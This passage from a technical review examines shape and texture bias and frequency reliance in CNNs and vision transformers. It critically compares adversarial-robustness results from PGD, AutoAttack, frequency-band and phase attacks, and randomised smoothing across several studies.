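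Networks without attention can have a stronger shape bias than networks with it. *Spectral-Adaptive Modulation Networks for Visual Perception* (2025) compares networks trained on ImageNet with identical augmentations. DFFormer and CDFFormer, which filter their features in the Fourier domain, had a stronger shape bias than ConvFormer, which uses convolutions, and CAFormer, which combines convolutions with attention. The Fourier filters adapt to each image and can pass any frequency band, so this result doesn't link shape bias to low frequencies.

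### What the shape-bias score leaves out

Shape bias is a ratio, so it doesn't show how well a network recognises either cue. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, give the example of a network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures. Its shape bias is 0.8, the same as for a network that identifies 80% of shapes and 20% of textures. A network's shape bias can therefore rise because it gets worse at recognising textures.

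The same networks can also look strongly or only mildly biased towards texture depending on which answers they are allowed to give. When Kim and colleagues let ImageNet-trained CNNs choose among all their classes, the CNNs identified the shape in 4% of cases and the texture in 21% on average. When they restricted the answers to preselected classes, the figures were 20% and 30%. Shape's share of the combined shape and texture answers was therefore 0.16 with all classes and 0.40 with the preselected ones.

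The "shape" in cue-conflict images may also consist largely of fine detail. Kim and colleagues found that networks' accuracy on the shape cue in each category correlated mainly with their accuracy on edge drawings and not with their accuracy on silhouettes. Edge drawings consist of thin lines, so a high shape bias could partly reflect good use of high frequencies.

To avoid these problems, Kim and colleagues built a new test, REFINED-BIAS, from 6,000 images in 20 categories. Ten categories, such as hourglass, have a distinctive shape, and the other ten, such as strawberry, have a distinctive texture. Each test image contains one cue, and the network ranks all its classes. The sensitivity to a cue is

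sensitivity = (1/N) Σ 1/rᵢ

where N is the number of images and rᵢ is the rank of the correct label for image i. A correct label in first place scores 1, one in second place ½, and one in hundredth place 0.01.

A standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49 on this test and 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. Swin and CMT (a transformer with added convolutions) were more sensitive to shape here than a plain ViT. But on the cue-conflict images, CMT had little advantage over the ViT, and Swin had a weaker shape preference. Better processing of local detail may therefore help a transformer recognise shapes, the opposite of what one would expect if shape were only coarse structure.

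The new test can also mislead, because it measures shape and texture on different categories. A network that recognizes hourglasses more easily than strawberries will seem to rely more on shape. Kim and colleagues validated the test partly by checking that training methods had the effects the researchers expected, so it is less useful as independent evidence about those methods.

### Suppressing shape, texture and colour separately

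*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) raises three further objections to the cue-conflict test. The texture cue includes colour and pieces of outline. It also covers the background as well as the object, so it takes up more of the image than the shape cue. The human participants answered by clicking on icons of object outlines, which may have biased them towards shape.

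Burgert and colleagues object mainly that the test measures preference rather than reliance. A network may classify an image by its elephant skin because the skin is more conspicuous in that picture, even if the network depends mostly on shape in ordinary photographs. They therefore weakened one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained, as a filtering test does for frequency bands.

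They used 800 ImageNet photographs in 16 categories, most of them images that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence. Each photograph appeared in its original form and in four altered versions:

- **Global shape:** they cut the image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces.
- **Local shape:** they did the same with a 6-by-6 grid, whose pieces are about 37 pixels wide.
- **Texture:** they applied a bilateral filter, which averages nearby pixels of similar colour and so smooths surfaces while leaving most strong edges in place.
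- **Colour:** they converted the image to grey.

Twenty people saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose from a list of category names, without icons. No one saw two versions of the same photograph. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and some of the networks kept:

| Observer | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
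| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXt | 93.8% | 60.6% | 91.0% | 96.1% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5% | 21.7% | 76.1% | 85.9% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| DeiT | 93.8% | 73.0% | 92.6% | 96.9% |
| Swin | 92.4% | 71.3% | 90.6% | 94.1% |
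| CLIP ViT | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The ResNet-50 with basic training lost about a fifth of its accuracy without texture but nearly three quarters without local shape. People also lost the most accuracy without local shape, though much less than the ResNet. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely on local shape, such as the form of an ear or a wheel, and have no inherent texture bias.

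ConvNeXt, the transformers and a ResNet-50 with modern training relied less on local shape, and the ResNet-50 did about as well as the ViT. EfficientNet and MobileNetV3 still relied on it heavily, so newer methods don't remove this reliance from every CNN.

The features a network relies on also depend on the kind of image it is trained on. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on other kinds of images, the networks for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture, and those for medical images relied more on colour. The satellite and aerial networks may rely more on texture because fields and residential areas often have characteristic textures but no fixed outline.

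Burgert and colleagues also measured what the operations did to the images. Shuffling the pieces left the high-frequency energy unchanged but reduced a measure of edge similarity to about a fifth of its original value. The large loss from shuffling therefore shows that the ResNet needs detail to be in the right arrangement, but not which frequencies carry that detail. Shuffling also creates false edges where the pieces meet, which could confuse a network even if it had little use for shape.

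The bilateral filter was milder, leaving 49% of the high-frequency energy with almost the same settings as in the main experiment, so the networks could use much of the fine detail. The ResNet with basic training still lost 20.5% of its accuracy, while the ViT lost only 7.9%. This agrees with the low-pass tests in which older CNNs lost more than ViTs.

The transformers kept more accuracy than the basic ResNet after shuffling removed local shape, so by this measure they rely on it less. Naseer and colleagues found that transformers prefer shape more in the cue-conflict test. Both results can hold, because a network can follow shape when the cues disagree and still classify images without it. Naseer and colleagues also found that ViTs tolerate other kinds of missing information. With half of each image's patches blacked out, DeiT-S was 70% accurate and ResNet-50 only 0.1%.

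### Comparing blur and distortion at equal damage

Burgert and colleagues' conclusion depends on comparing the performance loss from shuffling with the loss from smoothing. But shuffling may have destroyed more of the information that distinguishes a cat from a car than smoothing did. In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried to correct for this by scoring how much of that information each operation destroys.

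They built a set of 800 images by the same procedure, with Gaussian blur to suppress texture and grid distortion to suppress shape. Grid distortion bends the image smoothly, as if it were printed on a rubber sheet, and creates no false edges between pieces. They calculated the damage in four steps:

1. Describe each image by the strength of its fine and coarse patterns in different regions, using a fixed formula instead of a neural network.
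2. Find the combinations of these numbers that best separate the 16 categories in the unaltered images.
3. Calculate J, the spread between the categories divided by the spread within them, for the unaltered and for the altered images.
4. Compute the Semantic Degradation Index, SDI = 1 − J_altered / J_clean.

For example, if J falls from 3 to 2, the SDI is 0.33. Jiang and colleagues varied the strength of both operations and compared the networks' accuracy at similar SDI values. All five CNNs lost more accuracy under blur than under distortion. This result reverses Burgert and colleagues' ranking and suggests that CNNs rely more on texture than on shape.

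The next table gives the share of accuracy that each network kept at one representative strength of each operation. These two strengths were not matched by SDI, which may be why EfficientNet does better under blur here:

| Network | Type | Blur | Grid distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | CNN | 64.1% | 72.3% |
| ConvNeXt | CNN | 64.4% | 74.5% |
| EfficientNet | CNN | 75.5% | 72.7% |
| InceptionV3 | CNN | 66.5% | 70.0% |
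| MobileNetV4 | CNN | 71.0% | 72.1% |
| Swin-B | ViT | 79.5% | 84.2% |
| BEiTv2 | ViT | 86.6% | 87.2% |
| DeiT3 | ViT | 93.5% | 85.3% |
| ViT (ImageNet) | ViT | 73.1% | 78.4% |
| ViT (CLIP) | ViT | 85.2% | 85.9% |

On average, the ViTs kept 15.3 percentage points more than the CNNs under blur and 11.9 points more under distortion, so most of their advantage wasn't specific to fine detail. When compared by SDI, the ViTs had an advantage across most of the range under blur, but mainly when the damage was severe under distortion. The two groups also overlap, since EfficientNet handled blur better than the ImageNet ViT.

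Jiang and colleagues found a similar difference when they used the networks' features to predict fMRI recordings of brain activity in eight people looking at photographs. Blur and distortion reduced prediction accuracy less for ViTs than for CNNs. This shows that the ViTs' features kept more of the information relevant to those predictions, but that information may not have been about shape.

Blur tests frequency directly but isolates texture poorly, because it softens outlines as well as surfaces. In a 224-pixel image, the blur in the table, with a standard deviation of 2 pixels, halves the amplitude of waves at about 21 cycles per image and leaves roughly 1% or less of the amplitude above 56 cycles. A measure of how well the image's brightness gradients match the original fell to 0.57 under this blur, but only to 0.86 under Burgert and colleagues' bilateral filter. The loss of sharp edges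 may therefore have affected the CNNs in Jiang and colleagues' test as much as the loss of texture did.

ConvNeXt kept 91.0% of its accuracy in Burgert and colleagues' test, which spared most edges, and came close to the ViT. Under Jiang and colleagues' blur, it did almost exactly as badly as ResNet-50. It may therefore depend more on sharp edges than on surface texture. But the two studies may have used different versions of the network, and in *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification*, a larger ConvNeXt matched a ViT on low-pass images.

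The SDI also needs cautious interpretation because Step 2 can use up to 512 numbers per image to separate only 800 images, and J_clean comes from those same images. With so many numbers, even random features would appear to separate the categories, so some of the separation in the unaltered images is probably accidental, and a harmless change to the images could reduce it. Jiang and colleagues report broadly similar trends with three other measures of separation, but equal SDI values still don't guarantee that blur and distortion removed equal amounts of useful information.

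### Critical bands and shape bias

In the critical band masking test, people had a band one octave wide. Subramanian and colleagues describe the networks' bands as two to four times as wide, although the widest was more than four times as wide. Among the networks, a ViT-B had the narrowest band.

People choose shape almost every time in the cue-conflict test, yet fairly fine noise disturbs them most, which is a problem for the idea that shape is low-frequency. Subramanian and colleagues put the typical peak of the human band at 28 to 56 cycles per image, or patterns that repeat every four to eight pixels in a 224-pixel image.

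Among the 76 networks, those with narrower bands tended to have a stronger shape bias. Bandwidth alone explained 29% of the variance in shape bias, and bandwidth, centre frequency and peak noise sensitivity together explained 51%. Subramanian and colleagues single out the band's width, which suggests that shape bias is not simply a preference for low frequencies, because then the band's position should be the main predictor.

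These correlations don't show that a narrow band causes shape bias. The networks with the strongest shape bias included ViTs and scaled-up CNNs, so differences in scale or training could have produced both the narrow band and the shape bias. Cue-conflict images are also distorted photographs, so a network that handles distortion well may do better on both these and noisy images.

Both measurements have problems. Subramanian and colleagues define shape bias as the share of all cue-conflict images that an observer labels by shape. The usual definition counts only images labeled by shape or texture, so a network that gives the shape for 10% of images and the texture for 40% scores 0.1 by their definition and 0.2 by the usual one. Gavrikov and Keuper's revised masking test reversed the ranking of adversarially trained networks, so the 51% may not hold in other versions of the test.

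### Shape claims under direct frequency tests

Gavrikov and Keuper measured shape bias and performance on low-pass images in the same networks, 48 ResNet-50s with different training. The rank correlation was 0.66. Networks with a stronger shape bias therefore did tend to keep more of their accuracy when fine detail was missing, but one property was a poor guide to the other in individual networks:

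| ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Share of accuracy kept on low-pass images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| Training on images with randomised textures | 0.81 | 0.56 |

The second network followed shape almost four times as often but did slightly worse without high frequencies. Geirhos and colleagues had seen the same pattern. Their shape-trained ResNet-50 withstood almost every distortion better than an ordinary ResNet-50, but low-pass filtering hurt it more. They suggest that paintings had added too much high-frequency detail to the training images and that the network had come to rely on sharp edges. A network can therefore have a strong shape bias and still rely heavily on fine detail.

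The blurring tests on OpenCLIP models showed that frequency can still affect which cue a network uses. But how a filter changes a network's outputs depends on which frequencies contain each image's texture and edges.

Jiang and colleagues' test weakens the claim that ViTs resist blur because they recognise objects by shape. Distorting the shapes hurt most of the ViTs less than the CNNs, but it should have hurt them more if they had depended more on shape. A general tolerance of altered images explains more simply why ViTs resist both blur and shape distortion, though it doesn't explain why they did worse than CNNs in earlier tests that left only fine detail.

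Both suppression studies support the narrower claim that older CNNs lose more accuracy than ViTs when fine detail is missing. It is still unclear whether the CNNs lose accuracy because texture is missing or because sharp local contours are. Texture and contours can occupy the same frequencies, so no low-pass filter can separate them. The bilateral filter comes closer because it smooths surfaces and spares strong edges. Even the ResNet-50 with basic training kept about four fifths of its accuracy on images filtered this way.

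## Adversarial perturbations in different frequency bands

Adversarial perturbations test a network's sensitivity in the worst case. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, released in 2021 and revised in 2022, reports that the high-frequency part of these perturbations harms CNNs more than ViTs, as expected if CNNs are more sensitive to fine detail.

### Filtering a finished perturbation

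The study uses projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that needs access to the network's weights. Each step changes the image x to

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sgn(∇L(xₜ)))

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, sgn keeps only the sign of each gradient value, and α is the step size. Clip keeps each pixel value within ε, the attack radius, of its original value. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a radius of 0.001 is about a quarter of one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, and 0.01 is about two and a half steps.

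After 40 steps, the researchers subtract the original image x₀ to isolate the perturbation. They apply the discrete cosine transform (DCT), keep one group of coefficients, transform back and add the result to the original:

x_filtered = x₀ + IDCT(M ⊙ DCT(x_PGD − x₀))

The mask M is 1 for each coefficient to keep and 0 for each one to remove, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. In a grid of 224 by 224 coefficients, the low-frequency mask keeps a 32 by 32 square and the high-frequency mask keeps a 192 by 192 square.

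DCT coefficients are numbered in half cycles, so coefficient 32, where this study's high band begins, corresponds to 16 cycles per image, or a pattern that repeats every 14 pixels. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* starts its high band at a much finer 56 cycles per image.

The table gives the robust accuracy of ten networks on 1,000 ImageNet images:

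| Network | Low frequencies, radius 0.001 | Low frequencies, radius 0.01 | High frequencies, radius 0.001 | High frequencies, radius 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 74.0% | 59.8% | 70.8% | 40.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | 71.9% | 55.8% | 66.3% | 33.4% |
| ViT-L/16 | 74.9% | 50.2% | 72.9% | 47.5% |
| ViT-B/16-Res (hybrid) | 83.1% | 79.0% | 62.9% | 7.3% |
| T2T-ViT-14 (hybrid) | 78.0% | 75.8% | 49.6% | 3.1% |
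| T2T-ViT-24 (hybrid) | 80.2% | 77.7% | 58.3% | 8.2% |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | 69.4% | 60.0% | 56.6% | 6.7% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 80.3% | 76.4% | 53.1% | 6.8% |
| ResNet-50 (SWSL) | 78.2% | 71.6% | 45.3% | 2.2% |
| ResNet-50 (32x4d) | 75.0% | 59.0% | 47.7% | 3.3% |

The suffix 32x4d usually denotes a ResNeXt-50, a ResNet whose convolutions work on separate groups of channels. As the perturbation radius grew from 0.001 to 0.01, accuracy under low-frequency perturbations fell by about 16 points for both this network and ViT-B/16. Under high-frequency perturbations, it fell by 44 points for the CNN and 33 for the ViT. All three plain ViTs still classified at least a third of the images correctly at the larger radius, while no other network in the table reached 10%.

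### How the design affects the result

The filter acts after the attack, so it can leave one network with a much smaller perturbation than another. Suppose a PGD attack on network A changes a row of four pixels by +1, −1, +1, −1, and an attack on network B changes them by +1, +1, −1, −1. Both perturbations have the same size. A filter that keeps only the highest DCT coefficient preserves 85% of the energy of the first perturbation and 15% of the second. Network B then receives a much weaker perturbation, so higher accuracy would not show that it can withstand a high-frequency perturbation as strong as A's.

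The results in the table therefore depend on how sensitive a network is to a band and on how much of its own worst perturbation falls into that band. Both are informative, but only the first describes how the network responds to a fixed disturbance.

The same problem affects comparisons between the two bands. The low-frequency mask keeps 2% of the coefficients and the high-frequency mask keeps 73%. If a perturbation spread its energy evenly over all coefficients, the low-frequency part would be about a sixth as long as the high-frequency part, so it would not be surprising if it did less harm. Yet as the radius grew, ViT-L/16 lost almost as many points to low-frequency perturbations (24.7) as to high-frequency ones (25.4). Its score of 50.2% under low-frequency perturbations at a radius of 0.01 is the lowest of any network.

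Some accuracies also rose when the attack was allowed a larger perturbation. When the radius increased from 0.01 to 0.1, the accuracy of ResNet-50 (32x4d) under low-frequency perturbations rose from 59.0% to 61.5%. This could not happen if the attack found the most harmful low-frequency perturbation at each radius, because the larger radius includes every perturbation allowed by the smaller one. PGD searched over all frequencies, so the low-frequency part left by the filter was not optimized on its own.

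*A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) describes an attack that avoids this problem by applying the mask during the search. Even this attack puts a little energy outside the chosen frequency band if it uses the sign step. For example, the lowest-frequency non-constant DCT wave on four pixels has the values 0.92, 0.38, −0.38, −0.92. Keeping only the signs gives +1, +1, −1, −1, and 15% of the new signal's energy lies in the highest-frequency coefficient. The sign step in ordinary PGD also adds fine detail to the perturbation, whatever network is being attacked.

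The two masks also leave out 12,288 of the 50,176 frequency coefficients, or about 24%. That is the size of two 32-by-192 strips, which is what remains if the two square masks sit in opposite corners of the grid. With that layout, the strips hold patterns that are coarse in one direction and fine in the other, including fine stripes that run exactly vertically or horizontally. The study would then never have tested some very common kinds of fine detail separately.

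The study's results for unfiltered attacks are also inconsistent. For most networks, the unfiltered scores listed beside the filtered ones match the PGD results reported separately in the paper, but for MLP-Mixer and ConvNeXt-S they match the results for AutoAttack, a stronger attack. At a radius of 0.001, ConvNeXt-S is listed at 15.9%, although its PGD score elsewhere in the paper is 42.4%, not far below ViT-B/16's 48.9%. A reader comparing the unfiltered scores would therefore wrongly conclude that ConvNeXt is much weaker than a ViT under PGD.

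Finally, the networks were trained differently. The plain ViTs in the table were pretrained on the 14 million images of ImageNet-21K before training on ImageNet, while ResNet-50 (32x4d) was trained on ImageNet alone. The researchers chose public networks that had each been tuned by their own designers, reasoning that a common recipe could favour one family. They also point out that two CNNs pretrained on even more images were no more robust than CNNs without that pretraining. The amount of data is therefore unlikely to explain the CNNs' weakness, but this comparison doesn't show how pretraining affected the ViTs.

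### Why attention alone does not explain the gap

The hybrids are a better test of what attention contributes because they all use it. ViT-B/16-Res applies a ViT to the feature maps of a ResNet-50. T2T-ViT merges neighbouring tokens in several steps before the main transformer, which helps it learn edges and lines. Under high-frequency perturbations at a radius of 0.01, all three hybrids in the table did about as badly as the CNNs.

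AutoAttack widens these differences. It combines two versions of PGD with an attack that looks for the smallest sufficient change and another that uses only the network's outputs. The next table compares it with PGD at a radius of 0.001:

| Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 77.6% | 55.4% | 48.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | 75.7% | 48.9% | 39.8% |
| ViT-B/16, sharpness-aware training | 76.7% | 63.4% | 59.8% |
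| DeiT-B/16 | 81.3% | 46.6% | 20.4% |
| ViT-B/16-Res | 84.0% | 45.5% | 27.7% |
| T2T-ViT-24 | 82.2% | 47.7% | 20.8% |
| T2T-ViT-14 | 80.1% | 37.1% | 12.9% |
| Swin-S | 81.8% | 40.0% | 7.9% |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | 73.8% | 41.9% | 34.5% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 82.7% | 42.4% | 15.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 70.0% | 24.9% | 14.3% |
| ResNet-50 (32x4d) | 77.6% | 28.2% | 13.2% |

Swin-S, a transformer with attention in every block, scored lower than ResNet-18, which has none. MLP-Mixer also has no attention, yet it was more robust than every hybrid. Attention alone therefore cannot explain why the plain ViTs did well. MLP-Mixer and the plain ViTs both embed 16-by-16 patches directly, while Swin starts from smaller patches and limits attention to local windows. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* attributes Swin's weakness to these windows, but it doesn't test them separately from Swin's other differences.

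Training also affected robustness greatly. Three networks in the table share the ViT-B/16 architecture, but their scores under AutoAttack range from 20.4% to 59.8%. The highest-scoring one was trained on ImageNet alone, without large-scale pretraining. Its training used sharpness-aware minimisation, a method that looks for weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly.

A later review, *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026), contrasts 59.8% for ViTs with 16.7% for CNNs and wrongly credits the ViT figure to adversarial training that steers ViTs towards low frequencies. The 59.8% came from the network with sharpness-aware training, which was trained without adversarial images. The 16.7% came from VGG-16, the most robust CNN without attention in the original list of older designs.

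The researchers attribute the hybrids' weakness to convolutions and token merging, which they think help a network memorise fine patterns that recur in the training images. In their view, learning these patterns raises accuracy, but the patterns are easy for an attacker to disturb. ViT-B/16-Res fits this explanation, since it was 8.3 points more accurate than ViT-B/16 on unaltered images and 12.1 points less accurate under AutoAttack.

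The researchers also present pictures of the networks' early feature maps as evidence. The CNNs' maps contain obvious edges and lines, while those of ViT-B/16 contain hardly any. But to make the maps the same size, the researchers enlarged the ViTs' input images from 224 to 1,792 pixels a side. Each 16-pixel patch then covered an area only two pixels wide in the original image, so it rarely contained a whole line or edge. At the normal input size, each patch contains much more structure.

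The researchers also observe that T2T-ViT-24 withstood attacks better than T2T-ViT-14 and suggest that a larger share of transformer blocks helps. But T2T-ViT-24 also has wider layers and almost three times as many parameters, and among plain ViTs, the 8-layer ViT-S/16 was more robust than the 12-layer ViT-B/16.

Swin-S's accuracy fell from 40.0% under PGD to 7.9% under AutoAttack, while ViT-S/16's fell only from 55.4% to 48.1%. PGD had therefore missed many more harmful perturbations of Swin than of the ViT. The frequency-band tests used only PGD, so they may overstate the robustness of some networks more than others.

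All these gaps depend on very small perturbations. Saving an image as an ordinary 8-bit file would round away a perturbation of radius 0.001. At a radius of 0.003, AutoAttack reduced ViT-S/16 to 6.0% and both ResNets to 0.4% or less, and at 0.01 it left almost every network at zero. A difference that is large for tiny perturbations can disappear once the attack is strong enough to defeat every network, which helps reconcile the study with *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (2021). That paper tested six attacks and concluded that ViTs are just as vulnerable as CNNs when the attacker knows the network's weights.

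### Certified robustness

Unlike a failed attack, randomised smoothing can guarantee that small perturbations won't change a network's answer. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* uses a version that first passes each noisy copy through a denoising network. The answer cannot change, with high probability, for any perturbation shorter than

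R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the most common and second most common answers, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve. With the study's σ of 0.25, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a radius of 0.32.

This radius measures the length of the perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of its squared values. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 values, so changing each by 0.001 gives a length of 0.39. A certified radius of 0.4 therefore covers every perturbation that the smallest PGD attack could make.

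| Network | Certified accuracy at radius 0.1 | At radius 0.4 | At radius 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 59.4% | 44.2% | 20.4% |
| DeiT-S/16 | 63.5% | 49.5% | 26.0% |
| ViT, sharpness-aware training | 63.2% | 53.6% | 35.6% |
| T2T-ViT-14 | 40.4% | 33.5% | 18.2% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 51.6% | 39.2% | 18.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 45.8% | 31.4% | 12.7% |
| VGG-16 | 37.7% | 23.7% | 7.7% |

The plain ViTs again did best, and ConvNeXt again came between them and ResNet-50. DeiT-S/16 did much better than ResNet-50, although neither was pretrained on extra data.

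However, the guarantee applies to the denoiser and classifier together, and the researchers trained a separate denoiser for each classifier, which they found harder for ResNets. Without a denoiser, ViT-S/16 scored 5.0% on noisy images and the ResNets scored 6.0%. With one, the scores were 64.8% and 47.8%. The certified gap therefore comes at least partly from how well each classifier works with its denoiser. It also doesn't separate the effects of different frequencies, because the guarantee covers perturbations in every band at once.

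### Attacks on magnitude and phase

Kim, Kim and Lee, in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective* (2024), suspected that the usual attacks are unfair to CNNs because they tend to add high-frequency noise. They therefore designed one attack that can change the magnitudes, the phases or the pixels of an image. Writing M for the magnitudes and φ for the phases, the attacked image is

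X′ = F⁻¹{(M · δ_mag) · e^(i(φ + δ_phase))} + δ_pixel

F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform. The main tests optimise one of the three δ terms at a time and leave the others without effect. The algorithm minimises

λ · L₂(X′, X) − CE(f(X′), y)

The first term penalises the difference between the attacked and original images. The second rewards a high classification loss, where f is the network and y the correct label. A larger λ gives a smaller perturbation.

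Kim and colleagues compare attacks that change the image by the same amount, measured by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). For pixel values from 0 to 1, PSNR is −10 · log₁₀ of the mean squared change. A typical change of 0.01 gives 40 decibels and 0.001 gives 60, so a higher PSNR means a weaker attack.

Of the three attacks, the pixel attack was the most effective against ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, while the phase attack was the most effective against ViT-B, ViT-L and Swin-B. When the attacks were strong enough to succeed often, the transformers were at least as robust as the ResNets to changes in pixels but more vulnerable to changes in magnitude or phase. Above about 45 to 50 decibels, however, the ResNets were more vulnerable than every transformer to the pixel attack, and the ViTs did about as well as the ResNets against the magnitude and phase attacks.

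These results are compatible with the earlier ones. A PGD attack with a radius of 0.001 produces at least 60 decibels, well within the range where Kim and colleagues also found an advantage for transformers under pixel attacks. The two studies differ mainly in the strength and kind of perturbation they emphasise.

A pixel attack can in principle produce any image, including every image that a phase attack finds. If the phase attack fools a ViT more often at the same PSNR, the pixel attack must have missed some effective perturbations, so the result reflects a limit of the search as well as a weakness of ViTs. To check for missed perturbations, *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* had run PGD for more steps and found that the loss levelled off lower for ViT-S/16 than for ResNet-18, but the loss can level off even when PGD has not found the worst perturbation.

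Phase attacks also tend to make larger changes to natural images at low frequencies. Shifting a wave's phase by 0.1 radians changes the image by about a tenth of that wave's amplitude. In the earlier example, the amplitude was 16 grey levels at 4 cycles per image and 1 at 64 cycles, so this shift changes the image by about 1.6 and 0.1 grey levels respectively. An algorithm that adjusts all phases by similar amounts will therefore start with larger changes at low frequencies than at high ones.

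Even so, the phase attack mainly distorted high frequencies when it targeted ResNet-50 and low frequencies when it targeted ViT-B, Swin-B and DeiT-S. When Kim and colleagues confined the attack to a single band, high frequencies were the least effective choice against ViT-B, and an unrestricted attack was the most effective. Against ResNet-50, attacking only high frequencies worked better than an unrestricted attack. The unrestricted attack could have made the same high-frequency changes, so its weaker result again shows that the search was imperfect. The contrast between the two networks is still the most direct evidence from this study that they are vulnerable in different bands.

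Unlike the other transformers, DeiT-S was most vulnerable to the pixel attack. Kim and colleagues attribute this to its training, in which it partly imitated a CNN. A DeiT-S trained without a CNN teacher was more vulnerable to the phase attack, like the ViTs. However, imitating a CNN doesn't necessarily weaken a transformer against pixel attacks. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* reports that DeiT-B/16's accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 20.4% to 42.7% when it had a CNN teacher.

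To explain why phase attacks work well on transformers, Kim and colleagues gradually changed an image into its attacked version and tracked the direction in which the network's final features moved. On ViT-B and Swin-B, this direction changed sharply for pixel attacks but stayed nearly constant for phase attacks. They argue that a constant direction makes it easier for an attack to push the features in the intended direction. The published curves cover only a few images and two networks, so they offer limited evidence for this explanation.

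Two further experiments concern the importance of phase without any attack. In the first, Kim and colleagues combined the magnitudes of one image with the phases of another:

| Network | Labelled as the phase image | Labelled as the magnitude image | Other labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2.04% | 0.11% | 97.85% |
| ViT-B | 33.92% | 0.26% | 65.82% |

Both networks followed phase more often than magnitude, and the ViT followed it much more often than the ResNet did. The ViT still gave some other label in two thirds of cases. The ResNet may have failed almost completely because it uses phase less, or because the strange-looking composites disrupted its predictions more.

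In the second experiment, the researchers reduced all magnitudes by up to 90% and found that ViT-B was still 85.6% accurate, while reducing the phases did more harm. However, multiplying every magnitude by 0.1 multiplies every pixel by 0.1, which darkens the image but keeps its structure, including the balance between coarse and fine detail. Shrinking every phase angle moves the edges and destroys the picture. The comparison therefore shows that the networks tolerate dim images, but it doesn't show that the magnitude spectrum matters little.

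### Where the damage lies in adversarial images

*Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, from June 2025, examines the same question by filtering whole adversarial images instead of perturbations. It applies four attacks to images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Three of the attacks use a radius of 8/255, about three times the 0.01 discussed above. At each cutoff, the study compares a network's accuracy on low-pass filtered adversarial images with its accuracy on equally filtered originals. Lower accuracy on the adversarial images means that the part of the perturbation below the cutoff is causing errors.

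For CNNs on CIFAR-10, the gap was close to zero when only low frequencies remained. As the cutoff rose, accuracy on the adversarial images climbed to about 40% because more of the picture was visible, then fell to zero as the middle and high frequencies of the perturbation were included. For ViT-B/16, Swin-B and DeiT-B, the gap was already 10 to 20 points at low frequencies and grew quickly. According to the study, effective perturbations lie in the middle and high bands for CNNs and in the low and middle bands for transformers.

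The filter could cause part of this difference, because strong blur lowers the accuracy of CNNs more than that of ViTs. If a CNN labels only 15% of blurred originals correctly, the coarse part of the perturbation can lower its accuracy by at most 15 points, while a ViT that still scores 50% could lose up to 50 points.

A second experiment avoids this problem by exchanging frequency bands between an adversarial image and its original, which keeps all the image content. It confirms that perturbations in the middle and high frequencies cause most of the damage to an ordinary ResNet-18, whereas those in the low and middle frequencies cause most of it in a ResNet-18 trained on adversarial images. Training can therefore change which frequencies a model is most vulnerable to, even if its architecture stays the same. The experiment included only CNNs, so the claim about transformers still depends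 on the filtering test.

The names of the frequency bands don't carry over directly from one dataset to another. CIFAR images contain at most 16 cycles per image along each axis, which is where the high-frequency mask in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* begins. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) found that PGD perturbations of an ordinary ViT-B/16 on ImageNet had less high-frequency content than those of an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, but more middle-frequency content than those of an adversarially trained ViT-B/16. The paper scales each spectrum to the same maximum, so it compares only their shapes.

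Frequency may also help explain which perturbations transfer between networks. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* reports that perturbations computed for ViTs often fooled CNNs, while those computed for CNNs rarely fooled ViTs. The researchers suggest that fine patterns are specific to each network and that an attack on a ViT must use more general ones. They didn't test transfer separately for each frequency band, so this remains a conjecture.

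### Removing fine detail before classification

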